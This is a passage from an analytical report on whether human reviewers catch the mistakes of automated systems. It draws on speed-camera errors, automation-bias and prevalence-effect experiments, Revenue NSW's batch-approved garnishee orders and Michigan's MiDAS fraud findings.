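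Police chiefs also told forces to cancel pending cases whether or not the fault had affected them. The forces cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts after thousands wrongly fined for years* gives a total of more than 36,000 cases, or about 14 for every known false activation. Many of those drivers had presumably been speeding.

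The Home Office has since revoked the cameras' type approval, the official status that makes their data easier to use as evidence in court. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that it did so after joint testing with National Highways found a second possible fault. There was no evidence that this fault had affected any driver, and National Highways put the probability of the conditions that could cause it at no more than 0.1%, but ministers were unwilling to accept even a hypothetical risk of wrongful prosecution. National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the cameras' supplier, Verra Mobility.

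### Errors that nobody contests

The table sorts the errors by what a reviewer could have seen. New York appears twice because its two mistakes needed different checks.

| Case | Mistake | Visible or hidden? | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, 2019 | Speed too low for a ticket | Visible | The speed in the file |
| Baltimore, 2012 | Wrong speed reading | Partly visible | Images showing how far the car moved |
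| New York, 2024 | Ticket for a legally parked car | Visible to a reviewer who knew the parking rules | Parking signs or an accurate map |
| New York, 2024 | Fine during the warning period | Hidden in the video | The date when enforcement began |
| England, 2021–25 | Out-of-date speed limit | Hidden | A record of the limit on the sign |

The table cannot be used to estimate how common each type of error is, because known failures are a biased sample. Han was sure of the parking rules and persistent enough to approach a television station, and the driver on the M5 had a dashcam. A driver who only vaguely remembers his speed may assume that the camera is right, and even one who is certain he is innocent may pay $40 to avoid a day in court.

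Absurd errors are also easier to prove than plausible ones. Techdirt's *Human Review Useless In Faulty Speed Camera Case* describes a bus that a camera recorded at 81 mph in a 30 mph zone. The camera operator said human review should have caught the mistake. The bus driver pointed out that people might have believed the reading if he had been driving a car. An equally wrong reading of 41 mph might never have attracted attention.

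The sample is also biased against reviewers, because newspapers rarely report a mistake that an officer caught before the ticket went out. The mistake caught in Cedar Rapids became news only because a dozen others got through.

Baltimore's audit avoids part of this problem because auditors can examine tickets that nobody has contested. It still could not measure how well the reviewers performed, because that also requires knowing how many faulty cases they had stopped.

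## Why do reviewers approve what the machine proposes?

Psychologists can plant errors in an experiment and count how many go unnoticed. Their experiments suggest that people rely on a machine that is usually right, overlook things that rarely occur, and sometimes pay less attention when someone else has already done the same check. A conscientious reviewer can do all of this without realising it.

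### Looking without seeing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A related problem, automation complacency, is monitoring a machine too little because it seems to work well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both and proposed that attention explains them. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A police officer who fits ticket reviews around other duties may be in that position, while a contractor's employee who looks at flagged images all day has fewer distractions.

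Complacency can be hard to spot, because people may appear to be checking. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which some people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect an error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In another study, most of the airline pilots looked at the flight mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

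Cymek and her colleagues then ran an experiment that more closely resembles camera review. They analysed the work of 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received the same pictures after a robot had supposedly inspected them and drawn red squares around the defects. The researchers had scripted the robot's results so that it marked every defect in the first 240 pictures and missed five in the last 80.

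The students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who followed the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many.

Despite this difference, the two groups of students seemed to work about equally hard. Each picture was blurry except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the board a student uncovered and for how long. The groups hardly differed on either measure. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

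Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure attention directly. The students may have trusted the robot because it had been right 72 times in a row, or they may have relaxed because they shared the job with it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. The sample was small, and the result rests on only five defects.

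An agency that judges reviewers by how long each picture stays on the screen can catch an employee who approves cases in half a second. But this measure would not have distinguished the more careful students in this experiment from the less careful ones, because their search times were equal.

### When people overrule the machine

Not every experiment finds that people defer to machines. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a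 chosen applicant had performed.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

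The professionals followed both systems about equally, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

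The generic system nevertheless changed whom the professionals chose. Those working without AI favoured women, but those who saw the generic system's grades discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals in this experiment often ignored the machine, yet its bias still affected their decisions. A high override rate, meaning that reviewers reject or change a large share of the machine's proposals, is therefore not proof that an agency's staff think for themselves.

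People may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation to a recommendation did not change how much they trusted it.

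Gaudeul and colleagues cite other research with a similar pattern. In one experiment on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, because participants did not favour an algorithm's prediction over a human expert's. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

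The comparison with a human expert is a narrow test, because an official who trusts a camera exactly as much as a colleague would show no automation bias by this measure but could still approve the mistakes of both.

If these findings carry over to traffic fines, reviewers are most likely to correct a machine when they have an opinion of their own. They can form one from a picture of a driver's hand, but usually not from a speed reading. Selective adherence may also be unfair to some drivers. If the object in a driver's hand is unclear but the face is visible, a reviewer may be quicker to see a phone when the driver is someone he expects to break the law. The experiments did not test this on traffic cases.

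### Errors that seldom occur

Even a reviewer who distrusts the machine has to notice its mistake, and people tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), radiologists had raised the problem earlier, but Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to explore it.

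In the usual experiment, people search a series of images for a target, and researchers vary how often one appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. With a fourfold increase, someone who missed 8% of common targets would miss about a third of rare ones.

Other figures are higher still. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most a tenth of the images. It gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone probably does not explain the professionals' figures, since a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to see however often it occurs.

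According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who expect to find nothing look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that the target is absent, and become less willing to say that it is present. They therefore miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Habit may contribute, because a person who has given the same answer fifty times can give it again before finishing the search.

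The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a task in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. Participants made few errors overall, so the task may have been too easy for rarity to matter. If so, a reviewer may easily spot a sandwich in a sharp picture, even if it is the first in a month, but be more likely to miss a dark wallet in a blurred one.

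More time does not necessarily solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither of these helped people find more of the rare targets. The only remedy that worked was to insert bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms.

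The prevalence effect probably works in opposite directions at the two stages of a system like Queensland's, though this is an inference from the experiments, which did not involve fines. The camera company's reviewers pass on only about 5% of the flags they see, so genuine offences are rare for them. They should therefore lean towards finding no offence, letting off some drivers who were holding a phone and seldom accusing one who wasn't.

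Officials at the revenue office, by contrast, turn 83% of their cases into fines, so they rarely see an innocent driver. An official who has just seen five phones in a row may mistake the wallet in the sixth picture for another phone, because people raise more false alarms when targets are common. Looking for the machine's mistakes instead of phones makes little difference, because mistakes are rare and he is therefore more likely to miss them.

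The strength of this effect depends on how many of the cases that reach the official involve innocent drivers. Rejections at the revenue office are not especially rare by the standards of these experiments. But some presumably concern unclear pictures, so the share of innocent drivers may be much smaller than the rejection rate.

A careful first check can reduce the number of wrongful penalties, even though it makes innocent drivers rarer at the next stage and so easier to overlook. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 cases reaching an official are wrong and the official misses 10% of those, ten innocent drivers are fined. If a better first check cuts the 100 wrong cases to ten, and the official then misses 40% of them because they are so rare, four innocent drivers are fined.

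### What a second reviewer adds

Agencies often add another reviewer to reduce the risk of missed errors, and both Queensland and Victoria use pairs for some of their checks. The extra person helps less if the two reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose that software produces 1,000 flags, of which 20 are wrong, and that one reviewer has a catch rate of 70%. The catch rate is the share of wrongly flagged cases that a reviewer stops. This reviewer stops 14 and lets six through. A second reviewer then examines the cases that the first has approved, and either of them can stop the fine. The number of wrongful penalties is:

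wrongful penalties = wrong flags × (1 − first reviewer's catch rate) × (1 − second reviewer's catch rate)

The catch rates below are assumptions. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses the same 70% catch rate to illustrate the gain from two independent inspectors.

| Arrangement | Wrongful penalties | Share of wrong flags stopped |
|---|---|---|
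| One reviewer who catches 70% | 6 | 70% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% | About 2 | 91% |
| A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches only 30% | About 4 | 79% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70% on average, but find half the errors hard to see | About 3 | 85% |

In the last row, each reviewer catches 95% of the ten easy errors and 45% of the ten hard ones. Each still catches 70% overall, and neither knows what the other decided. But the errors the first reviewer misses are mostly hard ones, which the second is also likely to miss. If all 20 errors were hidden from both reviewers, they would approve every one.

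The table's figures also rest on the assumption that one rejection ends the case. But for Victoria's phone cameras, a team leader settles disagreements between the two verifiers. The leader may side with the verifier who missed the error, so the pair would stop fewer wrongful penalties than the formula predicts.

The 30% in the third row represents a strong form of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. This is likely to happen when two people check the same picture. The first may count on the second to catch any mistakes, and the second may assume the first has already caught them.

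Cymek tested this in two experiments that imitated breast screening. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E and had to ignore the similar letter F. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Nobody appeared to slack off. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, and pairs found about 71%, slightly more than Cymek expected from combining two people who worked alone.

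In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for those working alone. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine remaining targets, compared with 4.0 for first inspectors and 3.2 for those working alone. These differences in detection were not statistically significant, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

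Pairs still found about twice as many of those nine targets as people working alone. These results suggest that the third row of the table is too pessimistic for a reviewer who has nothing else to do. A more moderate estimate comes from the robot experiment. If a second reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion as the detection rate of the robot's partners, it would drop from 70% to about 55%. Between two and three wrongful penalties would then remain, compared with about two if the reviewers worked independently.

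Cymek reviews other studies that give more reason for concern. In a simulated chemical plant, people doing several tasks at once checked much less when they could see the ratings of an accurate colleague who had gone before them, but not when those ratings were hidden. In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. In another study, two people who monitored an automated system at the same time checked no more of its decisions between them than one person did alone.

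Hiding the first reviewer's decision therefore seems a sensible precaution, especially where staff are busy. But it can't make a later reviewer fully independent, because an official who receives only cases that a contractor has approved knows the contractor's decision before opening the file.

Adding a second reviewer also leads to more mistakes in the driver's favour. Pairs in both of Cymek's experiments raised more false alarms than people working alone. When reviewers are looking for wrongful penalties, a false alarm means dropping a valid fine. In the example above, 980 of the 1,000 flags are correct. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of those, one reviewer drops about 10 valid cases and two drop about 20. An agency that cares mainly about innocent drivers may accept the extra dropped cases.

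### How closely a laboratory resembles a fines office

These experiments ran at a realistic pace. Cymek's participants spent seven to nine seconds on each image and the students inspecting circuit boards spent 11 to 19, close to the ten seconds assumed earlier for Queensland's flagged images. As in many camera programmes, participants also examined still pictures one after another.

The errors are less comparable to those in traffic review. In the robot experiment, researchers measured whether people found defects that the robot had overlooked. In Cymek's second experiment, the scripted colleague never marked anything wrongly. A traffic reviewer has the opposite task of deciding whether something the software has marked is a mistake. That may be easier, since the reviewer knows where to look, so laboratory miss rates could exaggerate how often reviewers approve a visible error. But the label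 "phone" may also encourage people to see a phone.

Most participants in the inspection experiments were students or other volunteers working for an hour or two. Professional reviewers have more practice but also more time to become bored or to learn that the software is usually right. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to the prevalence effect, so experience does not fully protect against it. The rarity of errors matters too. Targets appeared in a tenth of Cymek's images, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. Few agencies publish enough to show where a fines office falls between these two rates.

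Laboratory participants also know they are being studied. Cymek and colleagues think this may keep them alert and that social loafing could be stronger in ordinary workplaces. Money and loyalty may also matter more there. In follow-up interviews with 13 professionals from the Joint Research Centre's study, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer whose company earns more when drivers pay more fines could feel similar pressure to approve doubtful cases, even if nobody tells him to.

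The same professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Traffic reviewers may have the same difficulty, because they don't learn of a mistake when a driver pays a wrongful penalty without objecting. One solution comes from airport screening, where the X-ray system inserts fake threats among the real bags. A fines office could similarly place cases with known answers in a reviewer's queue, unannounced. These seeded test cases would let the office measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one measured in students inspecting circuit boards.

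## Can one official approve thousands of penalties at once?

Seeded test cases work only if reviewers open cases one at a time. In New South Wales, an official could approve orders to take money from thousands of people's bank accounts after checking a single summary.

The orders came from Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and unpaid fines. A garnishee order instructs someone who holds money for a debtor, usually a bank, to pay it to the creditor. Historically, only courts could make one, after considering the debt and the debtor's circumstances. The Fines Act 1996 let the agency make its own orders without telling the debtor first.

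A garnishee order collects an existing fine, but it can do more harm than the fine itself. The NSW Ombudsman is an independent watchdog that investigates complaints about state agencies. Its *Revenue NSW* (2024) describes people who found out about an order when they couldn't pay for their groceries. By then the agency collecting the fine had sent at least three notices and, where possible, had the transport authority restrict the person's licence or vehicle registration. Someone who had moved house might not have seen any of the notices.

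### From a few thousand orders to 1.6 million

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021). The 2018–19 orders targeted 237,548 people, an average of nearly seven orders each. The agency often didn't know where a person banked, so its software tried one large bank and, if that failed, moved on to another. Its rules allowed up to 16 follow-up orders per person in a year.

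Most orders probably produced nothing. In 2019–20 the agency issued more than a million orders and recovered A$11.5 million. The average recovery was about A$500, which suggests roughly 23,000 orders, or 2%, brought in money. The agency had recovered A$10.1 million in 2012–13, before it automated the process. The 2019–20 total might have been higher if the agency had not suspended the system in March 2020.

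From January 2016, no person decided whether to make the automated orders. One program stored the debts, and another applied more than 130 rules to choose the next step for each debtor. To qualify for an order, a person had to owe at least A$20, be between 18 and 70, and not have contacted the agency in the previous two weeks. Every night the system sent the banks a file typically containing thousands of names.

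Staff intervened if the data contained certain errors. Otherwise, the system could add enforcement fees of up to A$170 to a fine and order a bank to pay the total before any employee had looked at the case.

### A page of green lights

In December 2018 the NSW Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW seek outside legal advice on whether it could automate these decisions. The agency didn't. Instead, in March 2019 it began requiring an official to approve each day's orders before the file went to the banks, a step it believed would remove any legal doubt.

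The official worked from a "Check Summary Report" covering everyone the software had selected that day. The report showed a red or green light for each of 11 inclusion criteria, such as being over 18, and 16 exclusion criteria, such as being dead, bankrupt or in custody. A green light meant that everyone on the list had passed that test. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole list.

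The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. An official who spent an eight-hour day on it would have had less than four seconds for each person. The report came with a spreadsheet of data from the files, but the procedure did not require the official to examine anyone's case.

The check was also circular, because the software had already used the same criteria to draw up the list. The NSW Ombudsman explains that a red light could appear only if the software had a coding error or its rules differed from those in the report. In practice, the lights were almost always green.

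One light on the 23 March report was red because the list included a company, which the automated process was not supposed to handle. Staff removed the company from the list and referred it to a team that could issue the order manually. An order against the company was still appropriate, so the check sent the case to the right team but did not prevent a mistaken order.

This kind of check can still be valuable. If a programmer accidentally removed the age limit, one red light could stop orders against hundreds of teenagers. But a computer could make the same comparison and block the file itself, much as an automatic check could have stopped the low-speed tickets in Cedar Rapids. The official adds little unless they look at something the computer has not checked.

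The lights showed only whether the software followed the agency's rules, so they would have been green even if a rule was wrong. For the cases this system handled, the Fines Act required the agency to wait 21 days after directing the transport authority to act against the debtor. A sample report in the NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices* shows that the agency had approved a minimum wait of 14 days after the licence or registration sanction. The two periods may have started on different dates, so the difference doesn't prove that any order went out too early.

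The official also could not see most errors in the underlying data. The criteria excluded people whose notices had come back as undeliverable, but not those whose mail a new tenant had thrown away. Other mistakes happened after approval, when the banks matched names to accounts. The NSW Ombudsman reports complaints that banks had sometimes picked the wrong account, such as one belonging to a customer with the same full name as the debtor.

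### What it means to be "satisfied"

This dispute depended largely on the meaning of the word "satisfied". Under the Fines Act, the head of the agency or an authorised public servant may make a garnishee order "only if satisfied" that the law permits enforcement against the person concerned.

The NSW Ombudsman asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, what this required. In their 2020 opinion, which the Ombudsman published in 2021, they called this satisfaction a "subjective jurisdictional fact". The power to make an order arises only once an authorised person has reached the required state of mind through reasoning. They concluded that the fully automated system was unlawful because no person had made the decisions.

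The step added in March 2019 fixed part of the problem, since an authorised official now made the orders. But the barristers could not tell whether the official was reasoning about the cases or just responding to green lights. The Act also allowed the agency to seize property or register a charge on the debtor's land instead of taking money from the bank, so the official had a choice to make. An official who approved every order because the lights were green would not be making that choice.

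The barristers did not object to batch approval in itself. In the cases the system handled, the Act said that enforcement "is to be taken", and many debtors were in the same legal position. An official could therefore decide about them together, and even leave their files unread, if the official first considered what kind of information the files might contain and reasonably concluded that it would not change the decision. For example, an official who had decided to make orders however poor the debtors were would not need to look up each person's finances.

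Revenue NSW later obtained a more favourable opinion from Michael Sexton, the state's Solicitor General, and the barrister Zelie Heger. They agreed that an official must engage in a real mental process, but thought the Act required the official to consider less. The table compares their views with those of Emmett and his colleagues, who wrote two more opinions.

| Question | Emmett and his colleagues | Solicitor General |
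|---|---|---|
| Can an official decide many cases together? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the official consider seizing property or charging land instead? | Yes | No |
| Must the official think about what unread files might contain? | Yes | No |
| Does the official have a general discretion not to enforce? | Probably, though with real doubt | No |
| Did the version in use from May 2022 comply with the Act? | No | Yes |

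The Solicitor General found no limit in the Act on batch size. But he acknowledged that a court might think it artificial to claim that a person could engage in a mental process about thousands of debtors at once.

### A tick in a box

The version that the Solicitor General approved followed two rounds of changes. In May 2021 Revenue NSW added two sentences to the report, stating that everyone listed fell within the relevant part of the Act and that the official confirmed the legal condition had been met. It also added five criteria for excluding people. Three excluded those who had applied for time to pay, had applied to work off the debt, or might qualify to have it written off. The other two excluded those for whom the agency preferred to seize property or register a charge on land.

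These names could be misleading. According to the NSW Ombudsman's appendices, a green light for "PSO preferred" (PSO stands for property seizure order) meant that nobody on the list had settled a debt after such an order in the previous six months. It did not mean that someone had considered whether seizure would be better.

The agency added those explanations of what each light meant in the second round, in March 2022. It also added a box with the words "By ticking this box I confirm the three statements to the right." The statements were that the official had read and understood the report, knew that the lights were not binding, and was satisfied that the law allowed enforcement against everyone listed. The third statement also gave the legal and factual grounds for that conclusion.

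The Solicitor General considered this enough because the report now showed the official every matter the Act required. The tick would also serve as initial evidence that the official had made a proper decision. He accepted that someone might tick the box without reading the report, but thought a court would probably infer that the official had read it unless the debtor could prove otherwise.

In April 2024 the NSW Ombudsman found that using the system to collect fines had been "contrary to law" from January 2016 to March 2019. From then until March 2022, using a later version had been "wrong", because the report did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record those decisions. The Ombudsman made no adverse finding about the version used after that.

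In the middle finding, the Ombudsman did not go as far as calling the orders unlawful, because the officials might have reasoned properly despite the poor paperwork. Revenue NSW insisted that they had, and that they understood the rules and the lights. The Ombudsman had no direct evidence to the contrary, such as officials testifying that they routinely approved the lists without thinking. The case therefore does not establish how carefully anyone read the reports.

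The later version's legality is also still arguable, because no court has ruled on it. The Ombudsman followed the Solicitor General's advice partly because state agencies can reasonably rely on it, and partly because the Solicitor General had seen Emmett's arguments but Emmett had not had the chance to see his. A court challenge is unlikely because a debtor who overturned an order would still owe the fine.

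The Solicitor General had argued that Parliament was unlikely to have required a detailed look at each case, partly because the agency had so many decisions to make. The NSW Ombudsman questioned that reason, because the agency could make so many decisions only by automating the process. When Parliament debated the law in 1996, it discussed licence suspensions and property seizures, but the Ombudsman found no mention of garnishee orders. Parliament had also allowed the agency to share the work among many officials.

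Some individual review would have been feasible even at the 2018–19 volume. Spending five minutes a year on each of the 237,548 people's files would have taken about 19,800 hours, or about 12 full-time reviewers at the 1,600 hours each assumed earlier. They could not have repeated the check before each of the 1.6 million orders, but they could have looked for a letter explaining a hardship or a sign that the debtor had never received the notices.

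The tick box did not require any of this. It made an official's approval of the orders easier to prove, but the official still did not need to know anything about a particular debtor. Reading 7,000 people's results as a column of green lights comes close to rubber-stamping, even if the official reads every explanation and ticks the box honestly.

The Ombudsman's first recommendation would give the official more to decide. Revenue NSW would identify any submission from a debtor and either send the case for manual handling or flag the submission in the report, so that the official reads it before making an order. In September 2023 the agency said it intended to make the adjustments the Solicitor General had advised and then restart the system, which it had suspended a few months earlier.

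### What protected people

Complaints to the Ombudsman fell sharply while the system was in use, but most of the fall came before an official began approving the orders. The table combines the Ombudsman's complaint figures with the number of refund requests that Revenue NSW received. Each year runs from July to June.

| Year | Complaints | Refund requests | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 220 | 1,236 | Volume of orders rising |
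| 2015–16 | 214 | 1,963 | Full automation from January 2016 |
| 2016–17 | 118 | 870 | Protected minimum balance from August 2016 |
| 2017–18 | 96 | 677 | More than 1.5 million orders |
| 2018–19 | 40 | 557 | Vulnerability screen from September 2018; official's approval from March 2019 |
| 2019–20 | 28 | 431 | System suspended from 24 March 2020 |

Under the protected minimum, Revenue NSW told banks to leave at least A$447.70 in the account, an amount that had risen to A$587.50 by April 2024. Before the minimum was introduced, an order could empty an account. Many of the people who complained accepted that they owed the fine but objected to being left with nothing to live on, which the minimum was meant to prevent.

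Refund requests fell by more than half in the first year of the minimum balance, and complaints fell by almost as much, even though the number of orders was still growing. The 2024 report's summary dates the minimum to March 2019, the same month as the official's approval, but the report's detailed timeline and the 2021 case study both give August 2016.

The vulnerability screen was a machine-learning model that estimated how likely a debtor was to be vulnerable, for example because of mental illness, homelessness or severe poverty. It used factors such as age, debts, past payment plans and whether the person's address was public housing. If the estimate exceeded 35%, the software excluded that person from garnishee orders. In November 2018 it excluded about 2,800 people, whose debts totalled up to A$27 million.

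Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret because the agency had identified only about 60,000 of its 4 million customers (1.5%) as vulnerable. By that count, a model that classified nobody as vulnerable would be right about 98.5% of the time but would protect no one. The share of vulnerable people the model identified would be a more useful figure. The Ombudsman did not examine the model's design.

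Complaints fell from 96 to 40 in the year the screen arrived. The official's approval began only in the last four months of that year. By then complaints had already fallen by 118 from their 2015–16 level, about two-thirds of the total drop to 2018–19. The approval is also a less plausible explanation because the official had no information about bank balances and, when the lights were green, no reason to remove anyone.

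Besides the minimum balance and the screen, Revenue NSW made other changes during the same period. It stopped charging A$65 for every order and told staff to consider a person's circumstances instead of giving a standard A$100 refund. The Ombudsman was also formally investigating it from March 2016, which may have made staff more careful. The figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm, because these figures include orders that staff issued manually and omit people who never complained. The suspensions make comparisons after March 2020 even harder. There were four complaints in 2020–21 and six in 2021–22, when the system was off most of the time.

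The system restarted in May 2022 with the tick box in place, and complaints rose to 18 in 2022–23. The NSW Ombudsman reported that since 2021 people had complained of losing large sums at once, losing welfare payments that federal law protected, or being left with less than the minimum balance. The banks were responsible for applying both protections, and did so after the official had approved the list.

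## Does human review do better in welfare, immigration and child protection?

The Revenue NSW official approved lists of debtors without having to learn anything about them. Caseworkers elsewhere in government can often read a file, talk to a caller or meet the person concerned, so they should find it easier to notice a machine's mistakes. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did often disregard scores that a software fault had distorted. But Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled.

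### Michigan: examiners bound by the software's rules

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find and penalise benefit fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When the software found a discrepancy between a claimant's benefits and the wages an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system treated them as having deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said elsewhere in the questionnaire that the mistake was unintentional.

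The agency posted a questionnaire to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account ten months after her benefits ended. Cahoo said she never saw it, and admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Because she didn't answer, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, as it was in her case. If a claimant didn't pay, MiDAS could intercept tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from the person's wages.

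The software decided many cases alone, usually at night, while agency staff took part in others. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so the two groups can be compared. The table's figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last column is calculated from them.

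| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

These figures replace a better-known error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. That rate came from a review of only some of the cases.

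Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not, but the investigators may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

Suppose the software was equally unreliable in both groups, so that 85 of every 100 people it flagged were innocent of fraud. If investigators confirmed all 15 genuine cases and ended with an error rate of 44%, they must have approved about 12 wrong cases and stopped the other 73, or 86% of the wrong ones. But if the cases sent to investigators were much stronger to begin with, they could have approved nearly everything and still ended with 44%, so the agency's figures don't show which happened.

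The more flattering interpretation is hard to believe given how staff worked. According to the court, examiners applied the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer. Even an examiner who read the whole file could not have rejected that finding without departing from the agency's own rules.

Staff involvement was also slight in some cases. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed handwritten answers he had given two years earlier into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases, and the software closed them about four hours later. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the files, but the system decided them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings. If the agency counted cases like these among the 22,589, its 44% figure includes data entry as well as real review.

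Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The software could not judge a claimant's intent, but a person might have settled the question with a telephone call.

The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended keeping an examiner in the process, with the software only proposing a decision. But the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, and none to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants, though that reluctance may have been one of the few protections claimants had.

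### Averaged wages

Many of the errors came from the wage figures. A hypothetical worker might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job, and claim benefits for the remaining eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings during the eight weeks when she earned nothing.

Michigan treated such averages as evidence of fraud. By the time of its interim count, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872. Averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the original decision.

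An examiner who knew about the averaging could have suspected that a figure was wrong, but would have needed weekly payroll records to correct it. The agency's notice to another claimant, Khadija Cole, listed her wages as exactly $733.45 every week for three months. An examiner couldn't tell from that number alone whether it was a steady salary or an average.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. Employers often failed to supply weekly figures, so the agency could not prove fraud and reversed the finding. The agency said that in most reversals people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. They may still have owed the overpayment, but the fraud penalty was wrong.

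The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a legal settlement that made the change binding. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as amended, now requires an employee to examine the facts and "independently determine" that a violation was wilful or intentional. For benefit years beginning in May 2017 or later, the agency must also have the employer's weekly wage information before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings. The wage rule addresses the averaging error more directly, because it gives the examiner the weekly figures that were missing.

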